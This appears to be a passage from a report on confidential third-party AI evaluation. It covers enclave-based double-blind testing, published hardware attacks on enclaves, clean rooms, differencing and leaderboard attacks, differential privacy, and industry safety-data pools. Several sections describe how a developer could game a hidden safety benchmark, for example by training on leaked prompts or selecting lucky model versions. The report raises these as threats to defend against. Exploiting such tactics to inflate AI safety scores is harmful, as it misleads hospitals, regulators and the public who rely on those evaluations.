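The 2026 trial used the protocol with hidden code and approved operations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent evaluator, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from the unused reserve of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. The prompts covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff then assessed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test, with private prompts designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore.

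According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) also states without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts. Trask and colleagues are more careful on this point in their technical report.

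AVERI couldn't inspect some of Google's code and had to rely on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Its source code is public, and an external party validates the build process, but each build takes private signing keys as an input, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical file.

Each of these gaps requires the evaluators to trust Google, the party the prompts were supposed to be hidden from. There is no sign that Google exploited any of them, and the project may be able to close them later. For now, though, the claim that Google *cannot* see the prompts is too strong. Google would have had to cheat deliberately to see them, but AVERI might not have noticed.

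The model was also an easy case. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Google had described Flash Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Flash Lite fitted on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues say that testing larger models will require clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, which they haven't built yet.

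The report gives no scores, so a hospital-software firm can't use it to judge whether Flash Lite is safe. It also can't show whether keeping the prompts secret made any difference. Testing the same model on similar published prompts would have helped, because a much better score on those would have suggested that the model had been trained on them.

Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing, but they don't say how many hours these took. Some of this work should be reusable if the same auditor tests the developer's next model with the same software, since the two sides could keep the contract and review only the changes. A new auditor would have to start nearly from scratch.

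### Limits on what leaves the enclave

A test that produces a single score releases almost no information from the enclave, but an auditor who studies the model's internals needs much more. Pour Demain's design would let auditors record activations, alter them during a run and obtain gradients, while the system controls and monitors whatever they take out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design, with a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals but not the raw weights, and output controls that limit how much they could extract. It describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

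The simplest control is a cap on how much data the auditor can take out. A model with 744 billion weights takes up 744 gigabytes if each weight is stored in one byte, so a 1-gigabyte cap would limit the auditor to copying about 0.13% of them. If each weight were stored in half a byte, the limit would double to about 0.27%. The cap has to cover all of the auditor's visits together, because an auditor that could take out 1 gigabyte every day could copy the whole model in about two years.

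A cap protects smaller secrets much less well, because a description of the model's architecture fits on a page and a single list of activations reveals the model's width.

An auditor could even work out some of the weights. Much of a language model consists of tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose the lists contain 6,000 numbers each, so that a table has 36 million weights. If the auditor can record the numbers going into the table and coming out of it, then 6,000 suitable pairs of lists are enough to calculate every weight in the table, apart from rounding errors. At two bytes per number, those pairs take up

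6,000 × 2 × 6,000 × 2 = 144 million bytes,

or 144 megabytes, so data on six such tables would fit under the cap. A model of this size would contain the equivalent of about 20,000 such tables, so the auditor still couldn't run a copy. But the developer might reasonably object to losing even six.

The cap should therefore depend on the test. If the hospital auditor needs only the model's answers to 1,000 prompts, at 500 words each and about six bytes per word, those answers take up about 3 megabytes. A 1-gigabyte cap would allow over 300 times that much.

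A cap on size does not keep the auditor's prompts secret. At 100 words each, the 1,000 prompts take up about 600 kilobytes, so the developer could receive the entire test more than 1,600 times before reaching 1 gigabyte. To protect the prompts, the enclave has to restrict the kind of data the developer gets, for example to one agreed number, with no error messages or logs.

### Attacks on the hardware

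Even a perfect limit on outgoing data does not protect trade secrets from someone who can read the enclave's memory directly. Researchers found several ways to do this in 2025 and 2026.

Some attacks require physical access to the server. The attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, then records or interferes with the encrypted data passing between them. KU Leuven, a Belgian university, describes an attack called Battering RAM that used a board costing less than €50. It worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, which followed in October 2025, also worked on the newer type. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that TEE.fail defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that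 the attestation keys they extracted also compromise Nvidia's GPU enclaves. An attacker could then run an AI model with no protection while appearing to run it in an enclave.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a board with $159 worth of parts could stop a server's memory from recording some updates. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack affects both Intel and AMD enclaves. On Intel TDX, the technology used in the Gemini trial, the researchers could forge an attestation, so a machine running malicious software would pass the auditor's check. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated some of their other results, such as reading another customer's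 memory, only in TDX's default mode. The forgery also works in the stronger optional mode.

Other attacks don't require anyone to touch the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD enclaves that can read and change protected memory and forge attestations. The attacker needs control of the host's most basic software, which a cloud company has. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, but on only one chip. Skyfall, an attack made public the same week, recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

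An attacker may also be able to redirect data without compromising the enclave itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a customer checks a genuine enclave but unknowingly sends encrypted data to a compromised machine. Tying the attestation to the connection is meant to prevent this, but the researchers tested seven ways of doing so and none stopped the attack.

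### How the chip makers responded

The chip makers treat physical and software attacks differently. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change Intel's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix, for the same reason. But AMD promises protection against a cloud company's software, and it has issued fixes for Mior and Skyfall. Some of these fixes still had to reach customers through server makers in November and December 2026.

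AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announces fixes for a flaw that required physical access, even though AMD considered the flaw outside the product's scope. So a chip maker may fix a physical weakness if it can, but customers can't count on this.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI was already sceptical of enclaves before most of these attacks became public. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that enclaves aren't secure enough against a hostile administrator who actively targets a customer. It advises people who distrust their cloud company not to rely on enclaves, and to use a provider they trust or their own hardware in a controlled place. It also found that customers of current cloud services couldn't check every layer of software in an enclave that runs a whole virtual machine, partly because the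 cloud company supplies some of them.

ANSSI still recommends turning enclaves on where they are available, as an extra layer of defence, because they make many attacks harder. These include attacks by other customers on the same server and by malware that has gained high privileges.

Ordinary software mistakes can be as damaging as hardware attacks. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two incidents at companies that run AI models in enclaves for paying customers. One company had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At the other, NEAR AI, attackers combined two flaws in the company's software to run malicious code in November 2026, while the enclave hardware worked as intended. Outside reviewers had noticed months earlier that part of this software had no password, but they missed the two flaws. In a third case, four volunteer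 reviews, including Miller's own, missed a weakness in another company's encryption. These oversights are worrying for enclave tests, which depend on each side finding anything dangerous in the other's code.

### When the developer owns the computer

The physical attacks undermine the assumption that breaking an enclave requires the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. A cloud company already has the servers and controls their software, so it could carry out such an attack without the chip maker's help.

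In the Gemini trial, Google both owned the model and ran the cloud service. It took little risk, because the weights stayed on its computers and AVERI had no physical access to them. The prompts were much more exposed, because only hardware in Google's data centre protected them from Google, and that hardware ran partly on code that AVERI hadn't inspected.

Still, Google seems very unlikely to have attacked its own servers to read some test prompts, since it would have risked a scandal for a better score on one benchmark. Accidents, such as prompts ending up in a log and later in training data, are probably a bigger danger, and an enclave is good at preventing them. The incentive to cheat would be stronger if a regulator used the score to decide whether the developer could sell its model.

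If the auditor owned the computer instead, the developer's weights would be at risk. The developer couldn't recall them after a theft, whereas an auditor whose prompts leak can write new ones. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways an attacker could get access to a server, including dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery, and government orders. A developer has good reason to worry about all three before loading its best model onto someone else's machine.

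Ideally, a cloud company that works for neither side would run the computer. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor AISI controlled the computer. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon all develop AI models, so a rival might not want any of them to hold its weights.

Another option is to follow ANSSI's advice and use a dedicated server in a controlled place. Both sides could inspect the server, lock the room and keep watch until the test ends and the enclave has erased its contents. This would make it hard to insert a circuit board during the test, but it wouldn't protect against a chip tampered with earlier. They would also need to install the latest fixes against software attacks. Guarding one server for a day or two shouldn't cost much compared with the legal work, but if the model needs a whole cluster, guarding it would be harder.

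## Data clean rooms and what a released result reveals

A guarded enclave can hide the weights and prompts while a test runs, but the result can still reveal secrets. Companies that combine customer or patient records have faced this problem for years. Many use a *data clean room*, a controlled environment in which several parties run agreed queries on combined data and receive only permitted results.

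Suppose a newspaper and a grocery chain want to know whether an advertisement worked. They load their customer lists into a clean room, which matches the lists and reports how many subscribers bought the product, without giving either company the other's list. Massey (2024), of the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, describes advertising as the most common use of clean rooms. Health researchers also use them to study how well a treatment works without exposing individual patients.

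A clean room's rules can limit what data goes in, what people may ask and what comes out. Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* describes all three kinds in a clean room where advertisers study who saw their ads. The software rejects queries that would export user identities, and it limits how often an advertiser can use the same piece of data. It also drops any row of results that covers fewer than about 50 people, or fewer than about 20 if the software adds random noise.

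In some clean rooms, people approve the queries. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how the French video platform Dailymotion used OpenMined's software to let outside researchers study its recommendation algorithm. The researchers wrote their code using mock data. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, which the researchers never saw. The researchers found that the algorithm didn't disproportionately promote suggestive videos. But Dailymotion could have refused the question, as could every other owner that had used the software. An AI developer with the same right could turn down any query about decimal points. CAISI (2026) has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined on testing AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential.

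Several other things have names similar to "data clean room". A clean team, used in company mergers, is a group of people, not a computer system. In clean-room software design, one team writes down what an existing program does, and a second team that has never seen the program's code writes a new program from that description. The second team can then show that it copied nothing.

An enclave protects the computation but doesn't limit what the result reveals. If both sides approved a program that printed every patient's name, the enclave would run it and print the names. A clean room's rules are supposed to forbid such a program. A clean room can run inside an enclave, but many don't. In one common type, according to Massey, the participants pool their raw data in a database and rely on a contract and filters.

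### The FTC's warning

In November 2024, FTC staff warned that data clean rooms don't automatically protect privacy. With most services, the companies have to set up each privacy rule themselves, and the default settings often give both sides full access to all the data. A firm that overlooks one setting could give a competitor its entire customer list.

The FTC's staff also pointed out that a clean room is one more place where data can leak, and that it can make personal data easier to sell, because a buyer can pick out exactly the records it lacks. AdExchanger's *The FTC thinks data clean rooms may have a few dusty corners* notes that the warning was a blog post, not an enforcement action. The point about defaults still matters in practice, so a hospital-software firm that agrees to put its logs into a "clean room" should find out which queries the room allows and who can change the list.

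### Three uses for AI safety information

Deployers could use a clean room to pool their records of failures. Suppose six firms sell hospital software built on the same model, and each has logged some wrong doses but too few to show a pattern. Together they have 240. Sorting the 240 by type of input might show that 170 involved a pasted table, so the developer would know where to look. The logs contain patient data, and a competitor could use any one firm's count in a sales pitch, so the room might release only totals that cover at least four firms. Getting six sets of logs into a common format could well take more work than applying the privacy rules. Massey found that some of the more sophisticated services had put more resources into making different databases work together than into advanced privacy protection.

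A developer could also match reports of misuse with its own records. For example, a security company might have a list of email addresses that criminals use, and the developer might want to know which belong to its customers. *Private set intersection* is a family of methods for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. In the simplest version, both sides compare hashes of their addresses, as rival developers can do with prompts. But anyone who can guess an address can hash it and check whether it is on the list. More secure versions use methods such as secure multiparty computation.

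A minimum group size can't protect customers in this kind of matching. The developer needs to know which accounts to investigate, so the result has to identify individual customers. Their protection depends mostly on which records go into the clean room and what the contract lets the developer do with a match.

The third use is testing a model on patient data that never leaves the hospital. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes MedPerf, a platform MLCommons built for this. A committee defines the test, and each hospital puts its own records into the required format. The hospital then downloads the model, runs it locally and calculates the scores. MedPerf uploads the scores only if the hospital approves them. In a competition on outlining brain tumours in scans, the platform tested 41 models at 32 sites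 on six continents.

Scores reveal far less about patients than the data that hospitals exchange when they train a model together. But the 2023 version of MedPerf did little to protect the model, since every hospital received a copy. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that a new version runs the tests in enclaves on Google's cloud. This version is supposed to hide the patient data and the model's code from everyone else, including Google. It relies on Intel's TDX, so the hardware attacks on TDX are a concern here too.

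In the brain-tumour work, one model was 95% accurate at one institution and only 63% at another. If the two had contributed equal numbers of scans and released only a combined score, that score would have been 79%, and nobody would have known that the model worked badly at the second. This is a problem for clean rooms in general, because the results that matter most for safety are often about one site or one small group of patients, and a minimum group size removes those results.

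### Subtracting one total from another

A minimum group size also doesn't stop people from combining results. Suppose the six hospital-software firms allow any total that covers at least four of them. Someone asks for the number of wrong doses at all six firms and gets 240, then asks for the total without firm F and gets 198. Both queries are allowed, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals that firm F had 42 wrong doses.

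This is a *differencing attack*, and it can happen without any planning. If firm F joined the group in March, anyone could estimate its figure by comparing the February and March totals. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that sees how many of its staff are having cancer treatment. If the number rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is having treatment.

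A clean room can compare each new result with the ones it has already released. In an example from Google's *Difference checks*, an advertiser learns that a campaign reached 400 people and later runs a query that would return 401 for the same campaign. The software withholds the second figure because the two differ by one person. This can be a nuisance for honest users, since repeating a routine query makes the software more likely to drop some results. The software also can't check results against figures the advertiser got elsewhere.

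With only six firms, there may be no safe way to release overlapping totals. The firms would probably do better to agree in advance on one fixed group and one set of questions.

### How many bits a score can carry

It is possible to put a ceiling on how much information a result contains. A *bit* is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a result with *N* possible values carries at most log₂(*N*) bits. For the auditor's 1,000 prompts, the ceilings are:

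| Released result | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Score rounded to a whole percent | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Exact number of correct answers | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Percentage correct on each of ten topics, with 100 prompts per topic | 101¹⁰ | 67 bits |
| Pass or fail on every prompt | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

Rajore and colleagues' work on secret benchmarks describes a system that computes a score of one or zero for each prompt and can then combine the scores into a single accuracy figure. Releasing the individual scores can reveal about 150 times as much information as releasing the rounded accuracy figure.

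None of these results is large enough to contain the test itself, because the prompts take up 600 kilobytes, or 4.8 million bits. But a single bit can reveal whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and that could be the most valuable secret in the test.

The information revealed by small results also adds up over repeated tests. If the developer tests 50 versions of its model and gets a rounded score each time, it can learn up to about 333 bits, or about 6.7 per score. It can use each score to decide what to try next, so later versions may fit this test better without being any better at working out doses.

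Even picking the best of the 50 would inflate the score. Suppose every version has a true accuracy of 90%. On 1,000 prompts, luck moves a score by about one percentage point, so the highest of 50 independent scores would be about 92%. The developer could then advertise a two-point improvement that doesn't exist, without having seen a prompt. The real effect would probably be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts.

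*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a more systematic attack on machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit lists of answers and see only their scores. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. The paper's experiment used 4,000 hidden answers for the competition's public ranking. By a rough calculation, submitting 1,000 random lists would let the attacker get about 61% of those answers right, although the combined list would do no better than a coin toss on any other questions. A developer that can't see the auditor's prompts can't submit a list of answers to them, but it could combine the versions of its model that scored best.

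### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, five tests might go like this:

| Version | Actual score | Ordinary rounding | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90.7% | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 89% | 90% |
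| 4 | 91.6% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 92% | 92% |

The developer can't tell from the Ladder's results that version 2 was slightly better than version 1, or that version 3 was worse, so it learns little from small, lucky changes.

The Ladder's released scores can only stay the same or rise, which limits the number of possible sequences. Over 50 tests with whole-percent scores, there are about 2¹³⁴ such sequences, so the developer can learn at most 134 bits instead of 333. It would usually learn far less. If the developer submits 50 equally good versions in random order, on average four or five will set a new record, counting the first, and not all of those will beat the previous record by the required margin.

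The benefit grows with the number of tests. If submissions rose from 50 to 5,000, the attack with random answers could make the error in an ordinary ranking ten times as large, while Blum and Hardt's upper limit on the Ladder's error would rise by less than a third. They also recalculated the ranking from a real competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically. The ranking hardly changed, so the method seems to do little harm when nobody is cheating.

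An entrant with several accounts can get around some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed to keep the error low grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor would therefore have to count tests by a developer's subsidiaries and partners as the developer's own.

The Ladder has a more serious drawback for safety testing, because it doesn't show when a score has dropped. If version 6 scored 80%, the Ladder would still report 92%. That hardly matters in a competition, where only the best entry counts, but a hospital needs to know if an update has made the model worse. The auditor could use the Ladder for versions still in development and release the real score of each version that goes on sale. This would reveal a little more to the developer, though probably not much if the developer releases only a few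 versions a year.

### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on any one record. Replacing one record can change the probability of any particular result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the parameter epsilon (ε) sets the limit. With an epsilon of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65. If a model that fails a certain prompt has a 40% chance of a reported score above 96%, passing it could raise that chance to at most 66%. The reported score is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model passed that prompt.

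The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise from a *Laplace distribution*, in which small values are common and large ones rare. *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy* (2018) gives the rule for how much to add:

noise scale = (most that one record can change the result) ÷ ε

The auditor's score is an average over 1,000 prompts, so one prompt can change it by at most 0.001. With an epsilon of 0.5, the noise scale is 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The noise would move the score by 0.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 0.6 points 95% of the time, which a hospital choosing a model would hardly notice.

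The protection weakens with repetition. If the auditor released the same score 50 times with fresh noise each time, the developer could average the 50 figures to cancel out most of the noise, and could usually work out the exact number of correct answers. *Basic composition* accounts for this by adding up the epsilons, so 50 releases at 0.5 have a total epsilon of 25. The factor of 1.65 becomes e²⁵, or about 72 billion, a limit so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. The developer may have learned much less than this limit allows.

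| Plan | ε for each release | Noise scale | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One release | 0.5 | 0.2 percentage points | 0.5 |
| Fifty releases with the same noise | 0.5 | 0.2 percentage points | 25 |
| Fifty releases with the total held at 0.5 | 0.01 | 10 percentage points | 0.5 |

The last plan keeps the guarantee but makes the scores nearly useless, since a model with a true score of 90% could easily be reported at 80%. Steinke proves that basic composition can't be improved for a guarantee this strict. If a looser guarantee allowed a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the formula for *advanced composition* in *Advanced Probabilistic Couplings for Differential Privacy* (2016) would reduce the noise from 10 points to about 7.6, which is still too much. The auditor would do better to limit the number of releases.

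Small groups need more noise too, as a scientist at the US standards agency NIST points out in its announcement of guidelines on differential privacy. If 40 of the prompts concern children's doses, one prompt can change that group's score by 2.5 percentage points. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise scale is then 5 points, which could hide a danger to children.

Differential privacy protects individual prompts or records, but it doesn't hide the model's overall behavior, such as its error rate. If the model gets 10% of doses wrong, the noisy score will show this clearly, as it should. The noise also doesn't hide which topics the test covers if the auditor publishes a separate score for each.

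Firms that pool their failure logs face a similar limitation. Noise that hides one patient's wrong dose doesn't hide a firm's total of 42. To protect a whole firm, the clean room has to treat everything the firm contributes as one record. Suppose each of the six firms agrees to contribute at most 100 wrong doses. One firm can then change the total by up to 100, and an epsilon of 0.5 requires a noise scale of 200. The true total is only 240, so the reported figure could easily be 40 or 440. Differential privacy works much better with thousands of patients than with six firms. A group that small may have to let a neutral body see the real figures and describe the pattern in words.

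## How rival firms in other industries pool safety data

Rivals in several older industries already share their real figures with an outside body. US nuclear operators have done so since 1979, airlines since 2007 and carmakers since 2018. Drug companies have pooled results from animal tests, and EU law requires chemical companies to share their animal test results.

A safety-data pool has worked if firms kept contributing, if it led someone to find or reduce a hazard, and if the firms' secrets stayed secret. Contributions are easy to count. Safety benefits are much harder to establish, because flying and driving also got safer for other reasons, and a programme can publish many reports without preventing any crashes. Secrecy is also hard to confirm, because a firm may never find out that a rival has learned a secret from the pool.

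### Airlines and the Washington collision

US airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. The airlines' data goes to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government and doesn't compete with any airline. The FAA (2020) told Congress that participants weren't willing to share sensitive data until there were rules for protecting it and removing identifying details.

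Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft's flight computers and reports that pilots file about their own mistakes and near misses. MITRE can combine these with radar tracks, weather and air traffic controllers' reports. If a pilot reports a rushed landing, for example, the recording shows how fast the aircraft was descending and the radar shows what other traffic was nearby. MITRE removes details such as the aircraft's tail number before anyone studies the combined record.

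The programme's rules limit use of the data to finding, monitoring and reducing systemic safety problems, and forbid using it to punish anyone. A board of FAA and industry representatives authorises each study. An airline that contributes can compare its own record with an anonymous average. The NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, tells its members that contributing gives them access to findings from the whole pool, and that many operators don't generate enough data on their own to understand their risks. Recruiters quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said business operators could take part "at minimal cost and under tight security".

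ASIAS easily meets the first condition. It started with a few airlines and fewer than one million flight records. By 2020 it had 45 airlines, including all the major US ones, more than 31 million flight records and about 500,000 safety reports. There is no well-known case of the pool leaking an airline's secrets.

The evidence of benefit is weaker. The Washington Times (2013) reported that an FAA official credited the system with helping to bring about 16 major safety initiatives. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counts 19 safety enhancements. Both figures are for measures adopted rather than accidents prevented. More encouragingly, the FAA quotes a United Airlines executive who said that an industry safety team had, for the first time, approved measures against a systemic risk without waiting for a fatal accident.

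On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, described the warning signs to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). A review of airline pilots' reports from February 2020 to October 2024 found 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport, or about 18 a year. But automatic tracking data from October 2021 to December 2024 showed that aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

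ASIAS had access to this tracking data, but nobody there was actively monitoring it. The Army wasn't a member. The airline was a member, but it couldn't see the tracking data and didn't identify the risk. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the contributing factors.

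A better pool might not have prevented the collision. The NTSB mostly blamed other failures, starting with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. Local controllers had proposed moving the route after a near miss in 2013, but the FAA didn't move it. Despite the rule against punishment, some FAA staff were also afraid of retaliation for raising safety problems, and a few would speak to investigators only because they had retired or were about to.

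Anonymity can also make it harder to warn the operators involved. Homendy explains that helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. An anonymous average can show that an airport has a problem, but not whose helicopters are involved. The NTSB wants the FAA to notify the parties promptly after such events and to publish a database of close encounters. Neither change would necessarily expose pilots' own reports, because radar can detect a close encounter even if no pilot reports it.

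Confidentiality also limits what the regulator can do. In 2013, the FAA acknowledged that its agreements with the airlines restricted it to some extent, but argued that airlines wouldn't hand over the information otherwise. In 2021, its inspectors still couldn't see the programme's national trends, which might have helped them decide what to check. The agency apparently still thinks confidentiality is worth these limits. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order from October 2026 that protects certain safety information shared by industry groups.

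### Carmakers and automatic braking

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) adapts ASIAS for cars. *PARTS*, a page by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, says that 13 carmakers have contributed data and the participating companies account for about 90% of new US car sales. MITRE holds the data, as it does for ASIAS. The government pays for everything except the carmakers' staff time, and members can leave whenever they like. All members must agree on every decision, and the regulator has one vote like everyone else.

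Carmakers tell MITRE which driver-assistance features they installed in each car at the factory and when they built and sold it. MITRE uses the car's identification number to match these records to police crash reports. Carmakers probably don't mind sharing the records much, since a buyer can usually find out which features a car has.

It isn't enough to count crashes, because some cars are driven more than others. MITRE therefore compares two types of crash. Automatic emergency braking should stop a car from running into the one ahead, but it shouldn't much affect how often other cars run into it from behind. Suppose cars with the feature hit the car ahead 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, while cars without it do so 100 times for every 100. The estimated reduction is then

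1 − (50/100) ÷ (100/100) = 50%.

The actual analysis also adjusts for things like the driver's age, the weather and the car's model year.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applied this method to data from nine carmakers on 98 million vehicles, matched with police reports from 16 states. The results for automatic emergency braking were:

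| Crashes into the car ahead | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Crashes with the feature | Crashes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 | 467,498 |
| Moderate injury or worse | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 | 37,663 |
| Serious injury or death | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 | 4,680 |

Pooling matters most for the estimate in the last row. A carmaker with only a ninth of these crashes would have a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points instead of five, so it could hardly tell a mediocre system from a very good one.

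The braking systems have also improved, reducing all such crashes by 45.5% in model years 2015–2017 and by 51.6% in model years 2021–2023. Other findings were less favorable to the carmakers. Braking systems designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by only 8.5%, and a system that only warns drivers when they leave their lane made no significant difference.

The 49% figure measures the effect of automatic braking, which carmakers were installing anyway, so it doesn't show what PARTS achieved. PARTS contributes by finding out how well the braking works and where it might fall short, but it's hard to say whether any carmaker has improved a system as a result.

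The latest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looks for conditions in which automatic braking may work less well. Among cars that ran into the one ahead, 25.4% of those on curves had automatic braking, versus 20.5% of those on straight roads. Among cars that were hit from behind, the shares were nearly equal, at 37.3% and 37.9%. This suggests that automatic braking is less effective at preventing crashes on curves. Cars with automatic braking were also overrepresented in crashes on wintry roads and in crashes with older drivers. These are only associations, because MITRE couldn't tell whether automatic braking was switched on, and the winter result may partly reflect regional differences in which cars people buy.

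To keep the results anonymous, PARTS requires each category of vehicle to include models from at least three carmakers. The studies therefore don't show car buyers whose brakes work best, and any member could veto a study that did. PARTS has succeeded in getting members to contribute data and apparently in keeping that data secret. It has found possible weaknesses but hasn't yet shown that anyone has fixed them.

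### Nuclear operators and their insurer

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realised what was happening in time. Nobody clearly warned the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania about the incident. Eighteen months later, they made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

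US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It circulates lessons from incidents and sends teams to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. The teams include staff on loan from other operators, who know what to look for. INPO gives the plant's owner a confidential report and an overall rating. The industry's chief executives learn each other's ratings in private, whereas aviation firms share anonymous averages.

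Nuclear operators have strong reasons to cooperate. They insure their plants through a mutual company they own, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Because they share the losses, operators have reason to care about each other's ratings. Under US law, they may also have to help pay for damage to the public from a serious accident at another company's plant. An accident anywhere can also turn voters and regulators against all of them. Electricity companies that serve different regions compete less directly than AI developers do, so sharing frank reports with their peers carries less commercial risk.

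INPO's record is mixed. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the problems persisted until 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board to change the company's leadership, and senior executives left. This suggests that peer pressure can be powerful, but perhaps mainly when backed by a regulator that can close a plant.

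INPO's reviews also failed to prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the early warning in 1977. In 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. Federal inspectors had missed the damage too.

Emergency shutdowns at US plants fell considerably in the years after INPO's founding, but the government tightened its own rules over the same period, so it's hard to separate the two effects. Outsiders can do little to resolve this because the inspection reports and ratings are secret. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued for INPO incident reports that the regulator held. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them confidential, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO does very well on contributions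 and secrecy, and probably fairly well on reducing hazards, but the public can't check much of this.

### Drug companies and their abandoned compounds

A drug company tests a compound on animals before giving it to people, and drops many compounds at this stage. The results often stay in its archives, where a rival working on something similar can't learn from them. In 2010, a group of European drug companies and research institutes began a project called eTOX to pool such results. Thirteen companies took part, with joint funding from the EU and the industry.

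Lhasa Limited, a non-profit software organisation in the UK, held the database as an "honest broker". The companies decided which studies to contribute and could restrict access to sensitive chemical structures. In return, they could search other companies' results and use computer models trained on the pooled data to predict whether a new compound would damage an organ such as the liver. Much of the work was getting old reports, written in different formats and vocabularies, into a single database.

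The project ended in 2016, but companies were willing to continue the work. A successor, eTRANSAFE, ran until 2023 and added data from human trials. Companies could choose what to share, which probably made the pool less useful. A company would be most reluctant to reveal a compound similar to one it still hoped to sell, though rivals might learn the most from that compound.

It's also hard to tell how many people or animals eTOX spared from harm. If a chemist searches the database, sees that a similar compound caused liver damage and drops an idea, no one outside the company would notice. The benefit isn't necessarily small, but it's hard to see, so the case for eTOX rests mostly on plausible reasoning and the companies' willingness to continue.

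### Chemical companies that have to share

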